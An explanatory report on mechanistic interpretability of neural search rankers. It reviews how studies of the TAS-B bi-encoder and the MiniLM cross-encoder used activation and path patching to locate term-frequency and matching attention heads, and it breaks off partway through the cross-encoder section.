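# Mechanistic interpretability of neural ranking models: which learned features recur across architectures

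## What is a ranking feature, and how do researchers look for one inside a model?

A neural ranking model, or neural ranker, is a neural network that takes a search query and a document and returns a relevance score. A search system scores many documents this way and lists them from highest to lowest. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network by working out what information each internal part carries and how the parts together produce the output. Its methods were developed mainly for language models that generate text. Since 2024, a few researchers in information retrieval (IR, the science of search) have applied them to rankers.

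In this report, a ranking feature is a relevance-related quantity that a ranker encodes or computes internally. The simplest example is term frequency (TF), the number of times a query word occurs in the document. In older ranking systems, engineers computed features by hand and supplied them as inputs. A neural ranker receives only text, so if its internal numbers encode a word count, the model learned it during training. Developers train these rankers on queries paired with relevant and irrelevant passages, most often from MS MARCO, a large collection drawn from web search. Finding out whether differently built rankers learn the same quantities requires comparing several designs, so the report describes those designs first.

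### The main designs

Nearly all current neural rankers are transformers, the type of network used in modern language models. They differ mainly in how early they compare the query with the document.

A bi-encoder, or dense retriever, processes the query and the document separately. It turns each into a single vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and scores the pair by the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Since the document vector does not depend on the query, a search engine can compute millions of document vectors in advance. *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models* (Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff, 2024) studies TAS-B, a bi-encoder with 6 layers, partly because repeated interventions require less computation on a small model.

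A cross-encoder reads the query and document together as one input and outputs one score, so every query word can interact with every document word from the first layer on. This is slow because nothing can be computed in advance and the whole network has to run once for each pair, so cross-encoders usually reorder a short list that a faster method has retrieved. Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Pathway to Relevance*, studied ms-marco-MiniLM-L-12-v2, a 12-layer cross-encoder. Its score is a logit, the raw output of a final classifier, and is on a different scale from a dot product.

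Late interaction falls between the two. ColBERT, its best-known example, encodes the query and document separately but keeps one vector for every token (a word or piece of a word). It scores a document by finding each query token's highest similarity to any document token and summing these maxima. Learned sparse retrieval also encodes the texts separately, but its vectors have one entry for each word in the vocabulary, most of them zero. The *Tutorial on Neural Lexical Search with Learned Sparse Retrieval* (European Conference on Information Retrieval, 2026) describes these representations as learned bags of words. SPLADE, a prominent model of this family, can give weight to related words that the text doesn't contain.

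An LLM reranker is a large language model that developers either fine-tune to score one document at a time or prompt to put several documents in order. Most of these models process text from left to right, so each token's representation depends only on that token and the ones before it. A fine-tuned model's score typically comes from its output at the last token.

A model's design limits which features it can have. A bi-encoder's document encoder does not receive the query, so it cannot count query words specifically. At most, it can record which document words occur more than once, and the dot product then emphasizes the words that matter to a particular query. A cross-encoder receives the query and document together, so it can count the query words directly. "Term frequency" is therefore a slightly different quantity in the two designs.

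### BM25 and the axioms

To look for a feature one needs an idea of what it might be, and most of this literature takes its ideas from BM25, the standard word-matching formula of search. Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, give the reference account of the formula. In the form that Lu and colleagues use, the score of document d for query q is a sum over the query's words t:

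score(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) × TF(t, d) × (k₁ + 1) / [TF(t, d) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |d| / avgdl)]

Here |d| is the length of the document and avgdl is the average document length in the collection. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is a weight that is high for words found in few documents. The constant k₁ controls how quickly repetitions lose their value, and b controls how strongly length counts against a document. *Which BM25 Do You Mean?* (2020) points to many variants of the formula, which sometimes give quite different results on the same test collections.

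If k₁ = 1.2 and the document is exactly average in length, the length bracket equals 1 whatever b is, and the fraction becomes 2.2 × TF / (TF + 1.2). Before multiplying by the word's IDF, one occurrence of a query word gives 1, two give 1.375 and three give 1.571. The second occurrence adds 0.375 and the third only 0.196, and this flattening, called term saturation, keeps the value below 2.2 however often the word appears. When the document is twice the average length and b is 0.75, the usual value, one occurrence gives 0.71 instead of 1.

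*A Formal Study of Information Retrieval Heuristics* (Fang, Tao and Zhai, 2004) gives one common form of IDF: ln[(N − df + 0.5) / (df + 0.5)], where N is the number of documents and df is the number that contain the word. In a collection of a million documents, a word found in 100 of them has a weight of about 9.2, and a word found in 10,000 has a weight of about 4.6. If a word appears in more than half of all documents, its weight is negative, so every further match lowers the score.

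Fang and colleagues wanted to state, as formal constraints, what any reasonable ranking formula, not just BM25, should do. IR researchers call such constraints retrieval axioms. Four of the five used here come from their paper. The fifth, STMC1, comes from *Semantic Term Matching in Axiomatic Approaches to Information Retrieval* (Fang and Zhai, 2006) and covers words that are related but not identical. The last column pairs axioms with parts of BM25, as Lu and colleagues propose.

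| Axiom | Rule in plain words | Example | Part of BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFC1 | At equal length, more occurrences of the query word should give a higher score. | Query "Quebec": "Quebec is a small city in Canada. Quebec" above "Quebec is a small city in Canada. a" | TF |
| TFC2 | Each further occurrence should add less than the one before. | Query "Quebec": going from "Quebec is old. It is cold. It is fun." to "Quebec is old. Quebec is cold. It is fun." should add more than changing the last "It" as well | k₁ |
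| STMC1 | Of two one-word documents that both lack the query word, the one closer in meaning should score higher. | Query "car": "vehicle" above "fish" | TF, extended to meaning |
| LNC1 | Extra words that are not in the query should not raise the score. | Query "Quebec": "Quebec is in Canada." at least level with "Quebec is in Canada. Road not taken is written by Frost." | b |
| TDC | At equal length and with equally many query-word matches, matches on the rarer word should count for more. | Query "hotels Quebec": "Quebec is cheap in winter." at least level with "Hotels are cheap in winter." | IDF |

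Fang and colleagues describe these constraints as necessary but not sufficient for good ranking, and none of the three classical formulas they checked met all of them unconditionally. BM25 violates TDC even in simple cases. Suppose a query has two equally rare words. Document A contains the first word three times, while document B contains the first once and the second twice. BM25 scores A at 1.571 times the words' shared IDF and B at 2.375 times (1 + 1.375). It therefore ranks B higher, as most searchers would want, and a consequence that Fang and colleagues derive from TFC2 also requires this order. Yet TDC as written also applies to equally rare words, and it requires A to score at least as high as B. So when a ranker violates an axiom, the ranker may have a defect, or the axiom may fit the case badly.

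Researchers can use axioms to build diagnostic datasets, which are collections of document pairs that differ only in the property an axiom concerns. For TFC1, Chen and colleagues made some pairs by appending one query word to the end of a document and others by replacing every occurrence of a query word with filler. When they appended a query word, they also appended a filler such as "a" to the unaltered copy, because TFC1 applies only to documents of equal length. Lu and colleagues extended the method to TFC2, LNC1 and STMC1. For STMC1, they appended a word related to the query word ("Toronto" for "Quebec") and compared the result with the original document. This test is looser than the axiom, which compares two related words with each other in documents that lack the query word. They built no pairs for TDC and studied IDF by other means.

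For the query "What is the acceptance rate at Wellesley?", a random draw may append "Wellesley" or "the", and "the" will hardly change the score. To deal with this, Chen and colleagues kept the 100 queries whose scores changed most on average. This gives a clear signal to trace, but it means the findings apply mainly to queries where repetition has a large effect.

### The parts of a transformer

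A transformer first splits the text into tokens and looks up a vector for each in the embedding matrix, a table with one row per vocabulary entry. Every token position then has a running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from the stream and adds it back, so later layers work on the accumulated sum.

Two kinds of block add to the stream. The attention block consists of attention heads, which move information between tokens. For each position, a head computes weights over the other positions and copies in a weighted mixture of information from them. "Head 2.3" is head 3 of layer 2, both counted from 0. TAS-B has 12 heads in each of its 6 layers, 72 in all. The feed-forward block, which many papers call the MLP, works on each position separately. Each of its neurons computes one number from the stream and adds a fixed direction to the stream, scaled by that number.

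BERT-type rankers, including TAS-B and the MiniLM cross-encoder, also use two special tokens. [CLS] comes first, and the model uses its final vector to produce the score or the embedding. [SEP] marks the end of a text, so the cross-encoder's input is [CLS], query, [SEP], document, [SEP]. Chen and colleagues discuss earlier studies of BERT that treat attention to [SEP] as mostly a "no-op", meaning that it does nothing useful.

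The score depends on the final vector at [CLS], and only attention heads move information from one position to another. A word count stored at the token "snowfall" therefore has no effect on the ranking until one or more heads carry it to [CLS], either directly or through other positions. This guides much of the search, because researchers can try to find the route the information takes.

### Probing and ablation

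Probing is the older of the two methods and requires fewer resources. The researcher chooses a quantity, such as the IDF of each word, runs the ranker on many texts, and stores the activations (the internal numbers) at one place in the network. The researcher then trains a small model, called a probe, to predict the quantity from the activations. The probe's accuracy on texts held out from training shows how well the quantity can be read from the activations.

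A successful probe shows that the information is present in readable form, but not that the ranker uses it. Document length, for example, is easy to recover from almost any network that keeps track of word positions, whether or not length influences the score. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent, since a simple probe can miss a quantity that the network stores in a complicated form. Chen and colleagues, and later Lu and colleagues, turned to interventions because they regarded the earlier probing evidence on rankers as correlational.

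The simplest intervention is ablation, which means removing a component's contribution and measuring how the score changes. Chen and colleagues did this both by setting a head's output to zero and by replacing it with its average over all documents for the query. Using the average is usually less disruptive, because a zero can give the later layers a residual stream unlike any that occurred in training, and part of the effect on the score then comes from that unfamiliar input.

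If ablating a component makes the score collapse, the component was needed for something, but the ablation does not show what. A head may matter because it counts query words, or because every later computation depends on some basic clean-up it performs. If the score does not change, the component may still contribute in the intact model, because another head may have supplied the same information during the ablation.

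### Activation patching

Activation patching is more specific, since it replaces an activation with the one that the same component produces on a slightly different input. In work on generative models the inputs might be "Paris is the capital of" and "London is the capital of", and the measure is how far a patch moves the answer from England to France. A ranker gives no answer of that kind, only a score. Chen and colleagues therefore adapted the method to pairs of documents for one query. Their example has the query "average snowfall nyc" and the document "The average snowfall is 75 cm per year in NYC." The perturbed copy has "snowfall" appended, the baseline copy a filler. The procedure takes three runs:

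1. Run the ranker on the baseline document and record the score.
2. Run it on the perturbed document, record the score, and store all the activations.
3. Run it on the baseline document again, but replace one activation, for instance the output of head 2.3, with the stored one. Let the rest of the network run on from there, and record the new score.

Researchers then repeat the third run for every component of interest. The filler also helps here, because it keeps the tokens of both copies aligned by position. Researchers can patch the whole residual stream at a layer, the output of an attention or feed-forward block, or a single head, either at one position or at all of them. To compare documents with different wording, Chen and colleagues sorted positions into classes: [CLS], [SEP], the injected word, earlier occurrences of that word, other query words, and everything else.

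The usual measure is the patching score:

patching score = (patched − baseline) / (perturbed − baseline)

Suppose the baseline document scores 100.0, the perturbed document 102.0 and the patched run 101.5. The patching score is (101.5 − 100.0) / (102.0 − 100.0) = 0.75, so patching this one activation restores three quarters of the effect of the extra word. A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it restored the whole difference. Scores above 1 occur when a patch overshoots, and scores below 0 when it moves the result in the wrong direction. In experiments that remove a query word instead of adding one, the perturbed document scores lower, so the patch goes in the other direction and the two documents swap places in the formula. The ratio can be misleading, most obviously when its denominator is close to zero.

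A high patching score is causal evidence that the difference between the two inputs, as it appears in this component, is enough to move the output. What can be concluded from the score depends on the pair of inputs. If the document already contains "snowfall", appending the word raises its count from one to two, so the experiment tests frequency; otherwise, it tests presence. The scores of several heads also can't be added to find each head's share of the effect. If one head passes a signal to another, which passes it on to [CLS], patching either alone may give 0.75, and adding the scores to get 1.5 would count the same signal twice.

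*MechIR* (Parry, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a software package that performs the three runs on both bi-encoders and cross-encoders. The leading tool until then, TransformerLens, was built for generative language models, and Chen and colleagues had to modify it for their own experiments.

### Path patching

In activation patching the whole network downstream of the patch is free to react. The result is a total effect, and it leaves open whether a head influences the score directly or through five other heads. Path patching is a stricter form that measures the direct effect of one component, the sender, on another, the receiver. An earlier version of the cross-encoder study, Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, sets it out in four runs:

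1. Run the model on the baseline input and store all activations.
2. Run it on the perturbed input and store all activations.
3. Run it on the baseline input with the sender's activation from the perturbed run in place. Hold every other component at its stored baseline value, recompute only the receiver, and store the receiver's new value.
4. Run it on the baseline input with that new value of the receiver in place, let the rest of the network react, and measure the change in the score.

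Researchers search backwards from the score, which is the first receiver. They find the heads that send it important information, then treat those heads as the receivers in the next round, and repeat until they reach the embeddings. They call the resulting chain of components a circuit.

Suppose that activation patching gives head A a score of 0.6, and path patching gives 0.1 for the direct path from A to the output and 0.5 for the path through a later head B. Path patching then shows that most of A's effect passes through B, which no single patch of A could have established.

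Because everything but the receiver stays frozen, a signal that travels from A through a feed-forward block to B does not register as a link between A and B. Lu and colleagues analyzed only attention heads and left the feed-forward blocks for later work, so they could have missed this kind of computation. The circuit is also specific to one perturbation. Pairs of documents that differ in the count of a query word can reveal the path that word-count information takes through the model, but not how the model handles anything the two documents have in common.

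Some later studies use other methods. Sparse autoencoders rewrite an activation as a sum of a few recurring directions. Integrated gradients and the information bottleneck trace a score back to the neurons or tokens that contributed to it.

### What it means for a feature to recur

The claim that the same feature, such as term frequency, recurs in two rankers can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may not support another at all.

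Saying that two models share a feature may mean that they show the same behaviour, such as scoring a document higher when a query word is appended to it. A diagnostic dataset can test this without examining the inside of either model. But BM25 also behaves this way, and it has no attention heads, so shared behaviour doesn't imply that two models work the same way internally.

The claim may instead be that both models encode the same information, which researchers can test with a probe on each. How interesting this is depends on the information. Word counts and document length are simple functions of the text, so we should expect a trained network to encode them to some degree. A finding that they recur therefore needs a comparison, for instance with a transformer not trained for ranking.

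A stronger claim is that the same kind of component computes the feature in both models, such as attention heads that link a word to its other occurrences. Testing this requires ablation or patching in both models, and components must be matched by what they do. Head 2.3 in one model has no particular relation to head 2.3 in another that was trained independently, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Head numbers can correspond only if both rankers were trained from the same pretrained network.

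The strongest claim is that two rankers run the same algorithm, meaning that they combine the same quantities using the same operations. Two rankers could both represent term frequency and IDF in attention heads, while one multiplies them and the other adds them. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to trace how information passes between components, change an intermediate quantity to see whether the score responds as the proposed formula predicts, and check that the formula reproduces the model's scores on new documents.

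These claims cannot be ordered so that each one implies those before it. The same algorithm can run in attention heads in one model and in feed-forward neurons in another. It can also produce different behaviour under different settings. BM25, for example, penalises a document for its length when b = 0.75 but not when b = 0.

Reproducing a study means repeating it on the same model, while replicating it means testing its finding on a different one. Usage varies between fields, but IR researchers know the distinction. Yang and Lin (2019), for example, described their aim in revisiting Fang and Zhai's work on semantic matching as "reproducing and generalizing" it. Reproduction and replication can fail independently. If a reproduction fails, something is wrong or unreported in the original study or in the repeat. A failed replication doesn't overturn the original finding, but it narrows the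 range of models the finding applies to. Under this definition, the same architecture trained again from a different random start counts as a different model, and testing a finding on it is the least demanding kind of replication.

Both the TAS-B study and the cross-encoder study examined a single model, and each leaves other models to future work. Few other studies exist so far. The programme entry for ECIR's *Tutorial on Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a half-day session held on 29 March 2026, called the area "largely unexplored in IR" and promised to go through "the few existing studies in depth". The schedule by Chen, Heuss and Eickhoff (2026), in *Tutorial on Mechanistic Interpretability*, lists vocabulary projections, circuit analysis, feature analysis and steering as core methods for language models in general, but only probing and circuit analysis under progress in IR. Two of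 the three presenters, Chen and Eickhoff, also co-wrote the TAS-B study, the cross-encoder study and MechIR, so much of the early evidence shares authors as well as methods.

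## Where does one bi-encoder track query-term frequency, and did repeat studies agree?

Three studies have used the same method to look for where TAS-B tracks term frequency. Chen and colleagues located the signal in four of the model's 72 attention heads. A year later, Savolainen, Amjad and Petcu (2025) repeated the main experiments and extended them to Spanish, Chinese and document length in *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models*. In *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*, Van Marken and Petcu (2025) also repeated the main experiments, corrected an error in the original code, and tested TFC2, the axiom that each further occurrence of a term should add less to the relevance score. All three studies used the same trained model, so any disagreement must come from the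 data, the code or the interpretation of the results.

### The test documents

Chen and colleagues picked the 100 most affected of the roughly 6,800 queries (about 1.5%) in the MS MARCO development set. They used the top 100 documents for each query, which gives 10,000 query-document pairs.

They made this selection separately for the injection test, which adds a query word to the end of the document, and the replacement test, which replaces every occurrence of a query word with filler. In a follow-up to the injection test, they added the word to the front of the document instead.

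Van Marken and Petcu found that the replacement test made 1,837 replacements in only 1,029 documents, about 10% of the total. The other documents never contained the chosen word, so their "original" and "altered" versions were identical and the patching score divided zero by zero. They dropped the test for this reason, and they were right to. In the first study, Chen and colleagues found no important heads in the replacement test and suggested that the heads only amplify relevance that a document already has. But the test could easily miss the heads whatever they do, because about nine in ten pairs contain no difference.

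None of the three studies reports how many documents in the injection test already contained the added word, so it is unclear how much that test measures frequency rather than mere presence. If the chosen words were as rare in those documents as in the replacement test, most of the evidence would concern presence. But the two tests used separately selected queries, so the replacement test's 10% figure may not apply to the injection test.

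The injection test had its own fault. In the paper's description, the baseline document has the filler at the end, where the other version has the added word. Van Marken and Petcu found that the code for the appended word put the filler somewhere else, which can misalign the two versions. If the filler is near the front, for example, every later word shifts by one position, and a patch intended for "snowfall" copies the activation of a neighbouring word instead. They moved the filler to the end and reran the test.

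Chen and colleagues themselves found a separate bug that affected the plots, and a corrected version of their paper lists the figures that changed. Their note does not mention the filler.

### Which tokens hold the signal

To find which document tokens carried the signal, Chen and colleagues patched the residual stream at the start of each layer, one token position at a time, and averaged the results by token class. When the word was appended, the tokens that mattered in the earlier layers were the added word and its existing occurrences in the text. In layers 4 and 5, the last two, the effect moved to [CLS].

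When Chen and colleagues put the added word at the front of the document instead, all of the importance shifted to it. They concluded that TAS-B stores most of its term-frequency information in the first occurrence of a repeated word. They say that documents in MS MARCO begin with their titles, so the model may have learned during training to give more weight to opening words. For five example queries, they also showed that the average score fell as the added word moved from the front of the document towards the end.

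Both reproductions found the same broad movement from the word to [CLS]. Savolainen and colleagues saw only small differences, such as a stronger effect at the added word than at [CLS] in layer 4, where the original map shows the two as about equal. They were less convinced that first occurrences count for more, because the strongest effects were at the added word wherever it was placed. Correcting the filler's position weakens that claim further. Van Marken and Petcu found that the correction shifted part of the effect from the earlier occurrences to the appended word, although the earlier ones kept some influence. They still read the difference between appending and prepending as a sign that first occurrences count for more.

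The prepending test cannot settle this, because the prepended word is both the first occurrence and the only difference between the two documents, so a strong effect there fits either explanation. The attention weights in the first study also suggest a more even spread, because the earlier occurrences and the appended word attend to each other.

Some of the agreement between the studies follows from the method. Before layer 0, the two documents differ only at the added word. If that word is a single token, patching its position turns the baseline into the other document and must give a patching score of exactly 1. TAS-B computes its score from the final [CLS] vector, so patching that vector must also give 1. Both scores would be 1 even in a model with random weights. Between these two points, the experiment can show whether the signal passes through earlier occurrences of the word and in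 which layer it reaches [CLS]. All three studies found that it reaches [CLS] in layers 4 and 5, but the result for earlier occurrences changed when van Marken and Petcu moved the filler.

By the same reasoning, later studies can quickly check whether their two documents are aligned by patching the added word before layer 0. If the patch does not restore the whole difference, the documents are misaligned.

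### Which heads carry it

Chen and colleagues found nothing notable when they patched the output of whole attention or feed-forward blocks, so they patched single heads, each at all token positions together. Four heads (0.9, 1.6, 2.3 and 3.8) restored more than the full score difference. The block patches may have missed this effect because they covered only one position at a time. An attention block's output is also the sum of its twelve heads, so heads that raise the score can cancel against heads that lower it, and Chen and colleagues found heads of both kinds.

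| Study | Word appended | Word prepended |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 0.9, 1.6, 2.3, 3.8 | Heads not reported |
| Savolainen and colleagues | 0.9, 1.6, 2.3, 3.8 | All heads close to zero |
| Van Marken and Petcu | 0.9, 1.6, 2.3 | 0.9, 1.6, 2.3, with a negative effect |

These results come from the top 10% of documents for each query. In the bottom 10%, the four heads had almost no effect in the original study, and van Marken and Petcu saw the same contrast with their three. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the heads strengthen an existing sign of relevance but cannot create one. That may be right, but the bottom 10% are the last ten of 100 retrieved documents, so they are not irrelevant texts. They may be less likely to already contain the word that the researchers added, since every document contained at least one query word but not necessarily that one. A head that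 links a word to its earlier copies has nothing to link if there are none. Separating the two explanations would require comparing high-ranked and low-ranked documents that start with the same number of occurrences of the added word.

Head 3.8 appears in the two studies that report no filler correction but not in the one that made it. The likeliest explanation is that Savolainen and colleagues inherited the error. They write that they used the final dataset as supplied because the original paper lacked the detail they needed to rebuild it. They mention no problem with the filler, and they recovered exactly the original four heads. The explanation remains an inference because their paper does not document where the filler stood in the files they received. Until someone checks those files, their result should not count as independent support for head 3.8.

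The two reproductions agree better on the prepended word than the table suggests. Savolainen and colleagues describe all the values as near zero, but add that the three lowest belonged to heads from the original four. Van Marken and Petcu found clearly negative values for their three heads. In both studies, the heads that help most when the word comes last are among the least helpful when it comes first.

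This fits poorly with the idea that these heads count query words. BM25 scores a repeated word the same wherever it appears, and a simple counter inside the model should too. When the word is at the front, patching the residual stream at its position still restores most of the score, so the information must reach [CLS] by some other route. Van Marken and Petcu refer to a fundamental difference in how the heads process the two arrangements but do not test what it is. On present evidence, the heads respond to a query word added at the end of an already well-ranked document, which is much narrower than tracking term frequency in general.

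Chen and colleagues found further causal evidence when they ablated the four heads, with zeros and with averages, and ranking performance fell markedly. They describe no control in which they ablated four other heads, so it is hard to say how special these four are. Removing any four heads might do harm in a model with only twelve per layer. Neither reproduction reports repeating the ablations.

### What the heads do

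Chen and colleagues call attention heads 0.9 and 1.6 "duplicate token heads". From the added word, these heads attend mostly to other occurrences of the same word, so they might count them. Heads 2.3 and 3.8, the "relevance composition heads", take the result from the residual stream and build a broader relevance signal for the document.

The evidence is fairly good for the early pair, heads 0.9 and 1.6. With the filler corrected, Van Marken and Petcu found the same attention to other occurrences of a word in both heads. A head that finds copies of a word could plausibly help count them, and patching shows that these two affect the score.

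The middle pair is more doubtful. The original argument drew on a plot of each head's effect at single token types. In that plot, the early heads seemed to recover more than 75% of the score from repeated words alone, and the middle heads less than half, but the bug affected these results. In the corrected plot, patching head 0.9 at the added word raises the score, as does patching head 1.6 at the earlier occurrences. Patching head 2.3 at the earlier occurrences lowers the score, while patching head 3.8 raises it both there and at [CLS]. The paper acknowledges that the division between early and middle heads is now less apparent from patching alone, and bases it on the attention patterns instead.

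Those patterns are not clear either. In the original study, the added word attends to [SEP] in head 2.3. Van Marken and Petcu report in their text that it attends to [CLS], but their figure caption refers to the separator tokens. The difference matters because earlier work on BERT treats attention to [SEP] as mostly a no-op.

The plots show attention from the added word to other tokens. An attention head copies information to the token that attends, so the plots cannot show the signal moving from the added word to the special tokens, although van Marken and Petcu's caption describes information passing to the separators.

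The idea that the early heads in TAS-B pass term-frequency information to the middle heads is still a hypothesis. Chen and colleagues said that testing it would require path patching, which they left for later work. Lu and colleagues raise the same limitation when they discuss the TAS-B study, and neither reproduction used path patching. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (2026) has since applied the method to this type of model, but it traces gendered words rather than term frequency.

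### Spanish, Chinese and document length

If the four heads implement a general mechanism, they should also respond to text in other languages. Savolainen and colleagues tested this on mMARCO, a version of MS MARCO in 13 languages besides English. They again took 100 queries, this time those with the largest relative change after appending a word, because the original paper did not specify which perturbation guided its selection.

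The token-level maps for Spanish and Chinese resembled the English one, with the effect starting at the added word and ending at [CLS]. The authors conclude that the location of term frequency generalizes across languages. But the method guarantees both of those end points. It doesn't determine how much other occurrences of the word contribute, and in Spanish their contribution was minimal.

No head stood out in either language, whether the added word came first or last. Savolainen and colleagues suggest that a model pretrained on English never developed clear attention patterns for other languages. The tokenizer may also play a part. An English vocabulary breaks many Spanish words into several pieces, so a head that matches whole repeated words in English would have to match sequences of fragments. TAS-B still responds to the added word, but without a strong contribution from heads 0.9,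 1.6, 2.3 or 3.8.

Their test of document length started from LNC1, the axiom that adding words outside the query should not raise a document's score. Adding a single filler word or off-topic word did not reliably lower the score. They then doubled each document's length by repeating "guantanamo", a word absent from all the queries and documents, and added padding tokens to the baseline to match the length. Patching then had an effect only at [CLS] in the later layers. Almost every head had a mildly positive effect when the extra words were at the end. When they were at the front, two heads stood out with positive effects and two with negative effects, all far weaker than those of the original four heads.

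Savolainen and colleagues read this as evidence that TAS-B stores document length at [CLS]. However, a document that is half "guantanamo" has changed in subject as well as length, and the test cannot show which change lowered the score. A simple explanation for the lack of any effect at the added words is that there are dozens of them and the experiment patches one position at a time, so no single patch can do much. The null result for heads does show that the four term-frequency heads do not react strongly to just any added text.

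### Adding the same word again and again

Van Marken and Petcu extend the injection test by varying how many times the query word is appended. For each K from 1 to 10, the baseline document has K copies of the word and one filler appended, and the perturbed document has K + 1 copies, so each comparison measures the effect of one more copy. Because the baseline always contains the word at least once, this test separates frequency from presence more cleanly than the original. The documents are less natural, though, since at K = 10 the perturbed version ends in eleven copies of the same word.

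TAS-B often failed TFC1, the simpler axiom, which says that another copy of a query term should raise the score. At K = 1, about 8% of pairs scored lower with the extra copy, even though the queries had been selected for their strong response to an added word. That share was roughly the same as in the ordinary append test. It rose to 39% by K = 10 and then levelled off. Van Marken and Petcu removed all of these pairs before looking for TFC2.

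Removing cases where the extra word lowers the document's score makes sense for locating heads, because the patching score is hard to interpret in those cases. If the baseline scores 100.0, the perturbed document 99.0 and the patched run 99.5, the patching score is −0.5 / −1.0 = 0.5. A head that accounts for half of an increase gets the same patching score. Savolainen and colleagues also ran into this problem and suggested developing a more adaptive measure.

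The filter seriously weakens the claim that TAS-B obeys TFC2. Van Marken and Petcu justify the filter by saying that TFC2 presupposes TFC1, but as they state the axiom, TFC2 only requires each gain to be smaller than the last. Gains of +0.3, +0.1 and −0.1, for example, satisfy it. In BM25, the gain shrinks but never turns negative, so the filter removes the very cases in which TAS-B departs from BM25.

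Filtering also inflates the average gain. If 61 of 100 pairs at K = 10 gain 0.2 and 39 lose 0.2, the true average gain is 0.044, but the filtered average is 0.2. Because the share of removed pairs grows with K, a curve across K compares different sets of documents at each point. The results support only the conditional conclusion, close to van Marken and Petcu's own wording, that the model's behaviour is in line with diminishing returns where another copy still helps. A better test of the axiom would follow the same documents from K = 1 to K = 10 and keep the failures.

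In the filtered data, two new heads, 1.0 and 1.9, had a strong negative effect in both low-ranked and high-ranked documents, while heads 0.9 and 1.6 stayed mostly positive. The study did not ablate heads 1.0 and 1.9 to test whether they limit the effect of repeated query terms. Head 2.3 is not among the heads the study highlights in this data.

To link the heads to TFC2, van Marken and Petcu averaged the absolute patching scores of each pair of heads over the top-ranked documents, for K up to 5, and fitted the curve a·log(K) + b. The fit gave a = 6.47, b = 0.67 and R² = 0.98 for heads 1.0 and 1.9, and a = 2.75, b = 0.73 and R² = 0.92 for heads 0.9 and 1.6 (an R² of 1 would be a perfect fit). They also proved that such a curve grows more slowly than any rising straight line, since the ratio of a·log(x) + b to c·x + d tends to zero as x grows.

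The proof is correct, but it holds for every logarithm and doesn't show whether TAS-B follows one. The evidence for that is a curve with two free parameters fitted to five values of K, and the measured values fluctuate beyond K = 5. Taking absolute values also hides that one pair of heads lowers the score while the other mostly raises it.

A more serious problem is that a patching score divides a head's effect by the total gain from the extra copy, which shrinks under diminishing returns. In the BM25 example with k₁ = 1.2, the second, third and fourth occurrences add 0.375, 0.196 and 0.121. A head that contributed a constant 0.1 each time would have patching scores of 0.27, 0.51 and 0.83, so the curve would rise even though the head's contribution stayed the same. The fitted curves therefore do not establish that these heads produce the saturation, and the effect on the raw score would be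 more useful to plot.

### What survives on the same model

All three studies found that the signal moves from the repeated word to [CLS] in layers 4 and 5, though the method guarantees part of this result. The repeat studies did not confirm the special role of the first occurrence as originally described.

The evidence for tracking query-term frequency is strongest for heads 0.9 and 1.6. They appear in every English test that puts the word at the end, both before and after the filler correction, and also when the document already contains several copies. The evidence for head 2.3 holds up when a single word is appended. Head 3.8 probably appeared because of the misplaced filler. There is good evidence that heads 0.9 and 1.6 match repeated words in their attention, but little evidence that the middle heads play a composing role.

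The agreement among the three papers is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be. Petcu co-wrote both reproductions, and both reused the original 100 queries for their English tests. A patching experiment with the same weights and nearly the same inputs should find much the same heads. None of the three studies tested an ordinary sample of English queries, so it is still unknown whether heads 0.9 and 1.6 matter for the other 98.5%. Tests of other rankers on this dataset would have the same limitation.

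## Does a cross-encoder compute a form of BM25?

The TAS-B studies found a few heads that respond to repeated words, but none traced the signal from one head to the next. Lu and colleagues traced signals between heads in the cross-encoder ms-marco-MiniLM-L-12-v2 (MiniLM), and they argue that it computes a semantic variant of BM25, with counterparts for term frequency, saturation, document length and IDF.

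Between the first and final versions of their paper, the title changed from a cross-encoder that "rediscovers" this variant of BM25 to cross-encoders that "implement" it, although both versions study only one model. The circuit and the fit are the same in both. The final version adds two small applications, which the first version left to future work, and checks on how the model handles IDF.

The paper traces the circuit backwards from the score, but it is easier to follow forwards. Its example pairs the query "Where is Wellesley" with the document "Wellesley is a college in Massachusetts."

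### Matching query words to document words

The circuit begins with 13 "Matching Heads" in the first nine layers. Layer 8 has three of them (8.0, 8.1 and 8.8), layers 5 and 6 have two each (5.7 and 5.9, 6.3 and 6.5), and the other six layers have one each (0.8, 1.7, 2.1, 3.1, 4.9 and 7.9). In these heads, a token attends strongly to copies of itself and mildly to related words. For example, "Wellesley" in the query attends to "Wellesley" in the document and, more weakly, to "college". Lu and colleagues call a query token's total attention to the document tokens soft term frequency, or soft-TF. It works like a word count that also includes near matches at a lower weight.

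To test whether attention follows meaning, they correlated it with the cosine similarity of each pair of tokens, which measures how closely the tokens' vectors align. The correlation averaged 0.500 in the Matching Heads and 0.132 in the others. They then replaced the outputs of all 13 heads with their averages. For documents with an added query word, the mean logit fell from 5.146 to −4.394, equivalent to the predicted probability of relevance falling from about 99% to 1%. For documents with an added related word, it fell from −1.998 to −4.611.

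MiniLM clearly needs these heads, but the authors report no comparison with ablating 13 other heads, so the ablation alone doesn't show that these are special. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2026) provides independent support. It ranks the same model's heads with a gradient-based method and finds eight Matching Heads in the top ten.

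Path patching into the Matching Heads showed that their main direct input is the token embeddings, even for heads as late as layer 8, with little from earlier attention or feed-forward blocks. This suggests that the heads are "semantic" only in a narrow sense, in that they mostly compare words out of context, using similarities already in the embedding matrix. The test data favour this result. For each query word, GPT-4o (a language model from OpenAI) proposed 20 related words, and the authors appended the one with the most similar embedding. Such data are unlikely to reveal a component that matches meaning in context, such as one that distinguishes a river bank from a savings bank.

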